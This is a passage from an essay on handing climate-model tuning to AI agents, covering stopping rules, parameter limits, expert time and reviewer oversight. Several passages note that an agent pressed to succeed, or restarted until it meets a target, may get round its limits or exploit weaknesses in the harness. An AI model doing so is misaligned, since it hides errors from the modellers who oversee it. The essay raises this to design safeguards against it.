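Suppose that a model absorbs 3 watts per square metre too much sunlight because its sea ice is too dark, though nobody has found the cause yet. Its outgoing heat is correct. People let an agent adjust two cloud parameters:

| Parameter | Starting value | Permitted range | Effect of a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenness of low clouds | 0.70 | 0.65 to 0.80 | Raising it by 0.01 cuts absorbed sunlight by 0.2 W/m² |
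| Fall-speed factor for ice | 0.8 | 0.3 to 2.0 | Lowering it by 0.1 cuts absorbed sunlight by 0.6 and outgoing heat by 0.5 W/m² |

Before the first run, they also write down the tolerances. As at IPSL, the net balance must be within 0.2 watts per square metre of its target, and absorbed sunlight and outgoing heat must each be within 5 of the observations. They set a budget of 300 runs and put some tests aside. The work then proceeds as follows:

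1. The agent looks for every acceptable setting, for example by history matching, which Williamson, Blaker and Sinha (2017), in *Tuning without over-tuning*, applied to the NEMO ocean model.
2. It finds none. With both parameters at the ends of their ranges, absorbed sunlight falls by 5 and outgoing heat by 2.5, which leaves a surplus of 3 − 5 + 2.5 = 0.5. The agent stops and reports which limits it reached and how much error remains.
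3. A modeller decides what to do next. Raising the upper limit for evenness from 0.80 to 0.825 would remove the surplus and hide the dark ice. The modeller instead asks for maps, sees that the extra sunlight enters over sea ice in summer, and corrects the ice. The surplus falls from 3 to 0.4.
4. The agent searches again and returns three versions that meet all the tolerances.
5. Someone who did not tune the model judges them on the unseen tests, which include the cover of high cloud.

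| Version | Evenness | Fall-speed factor | Error in absorbed sunlight and in outgoing heat (W/m²) | Net error (W/m²) | Unseen test: error in high cloud (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.72 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0 | −1 |
| B | 0.74 | 1.2 | +2.0 | 0 | −7 |
| C | 0.705 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0 | +3 |

If the tests allow an error of 5 points in high cloud, B fails. The centre can publish both A and C. Before anyone uses either version for projections, the reviewer should also test it in a warmer or colder climate.

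The stopping rules matter most at the second step. Tirapongprasert and Ho told their agent to stop when the mismatch fell below the expected noise or when the computing budget ran out. In their instructions, they described running out of budget as "a valid, informative outcome, not a failure to hide". That wording is worth copying, because an agent that must succeed has a reason to get round the limits. A climate centre should add at least two more rules, telling the agent to stop when a parameter nears its limit and when it can improve one target only by pushing another outside its tolerance.

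"Close" needs a number. To keep land parameters within physical bounds, the legoESM team used a formula of this kind:

value = lower limit + (upper limit − lower limit) / (1 + e^(−z))

The search can change z freely, but the parameter can never reach either limit. At z = 3, the parameter is 95 per cent of the way along its range, and larger values of z move it only slightly further. An alarm set to go off at the limit would never go off, so the harness could trigger it at 95 per cent.

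For its hardest programming problems, the legoESM team used a loop that kept restarting an agent on the same task, with the latest test results, until it met a target, instead of stopping early. This worked well for removing the traces of the grid, because a correct answer existed and the team could recognise it. In the example above, the only permitted answer was that the target was out of reach. Restarting the agent until it met that target would make the agent more likely to exploit any weakness in the harness.

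### Would people decide any better?

People overtune too. Human modellers produced the clouds that are too few and too bright, and the modeller in the example might well have raised the limit to 0.825 as a deadline approached. An agent would at least apply a stopping rule the same way every time. This is a good reason to make people commit to limits in advance, and to require a second person's agreement before anyone changes a range or tolerance after seeing results. It is a weaker reason to let agents set the limits, because people gave the agents their targets and ranges in the published calibration studies, so the results don't show whether agents would choose them well. A centre could test this by asking an agent and several experts to propose ranges separately before any tuning, then checking both sets against studies of individual processes.

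Expert time is scarce too. Li and colleagues point out that calibrating a river model takes an expert for each basin, and the work doesn't carry over to the next one. Hourdin and colleagues write that much of the skill in climate tuning belongs to a few people with long experience of one model. Delegation saves little time if every decision still depends on these experts.

Lamb recorded how much expert time agents needed for four programming tasks.

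| Task | Prompts | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|
| Translate four published rain schemes into new code | 5 | 0.5 |
| Rebuild a neural-network scheme from 2020 | 25 | 4.0 |
| Rebuild a more complex neural-network scheme | 36 | 7.1 |
| Develop a new neural-network scheme | 131 | 22.0 |

Experts spent the least time where published equations already specified what the code should do, and the most where they had nothing to copy. They could similarly save time in tuning by leaving the runs to the agent. Spending five minutes on each of the 2,400 simulations that IPSL ran would take a modeller 200 hours. Setting the agent's limits, dealing with the few times it stops and judging a handful of model versions should take far less.

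Delegating tuning to agents gives modellers less practice at it. Hourdin and colleagues note that modellers learn how the climate works by tuning, because they see what each parameter does. Someone who has never tuned a model may not be able to judge whether a 92-micrometre raindrop is acceptable. Centres that delegate most of their tuning may therefore need to have their younger scientists tune some versions by hand, even when an agent could do it faster.

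The hardest problem is that reviewers may approve things they can't check. At 200 lines an hour, reading legoESM's code and tests once would take more than 7,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work. Nobody will do that, so a reviewer's approval of the whole model means little. Approval means more when reviewers answer narrow questions where a wrong answer would be noticed, such as whether each process contributes the right amount in a given region.

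A centre can also test its reviewers by slipping a version with a known fault, such as ice that is too dark and clouds that mask the error, among the versions an agent returns. If reviewers regularly approve the faulty version, the centre has little reason to trust their approval of the others. Giving the same test to a reviewing agent would show whether people and agents miss the same faults.
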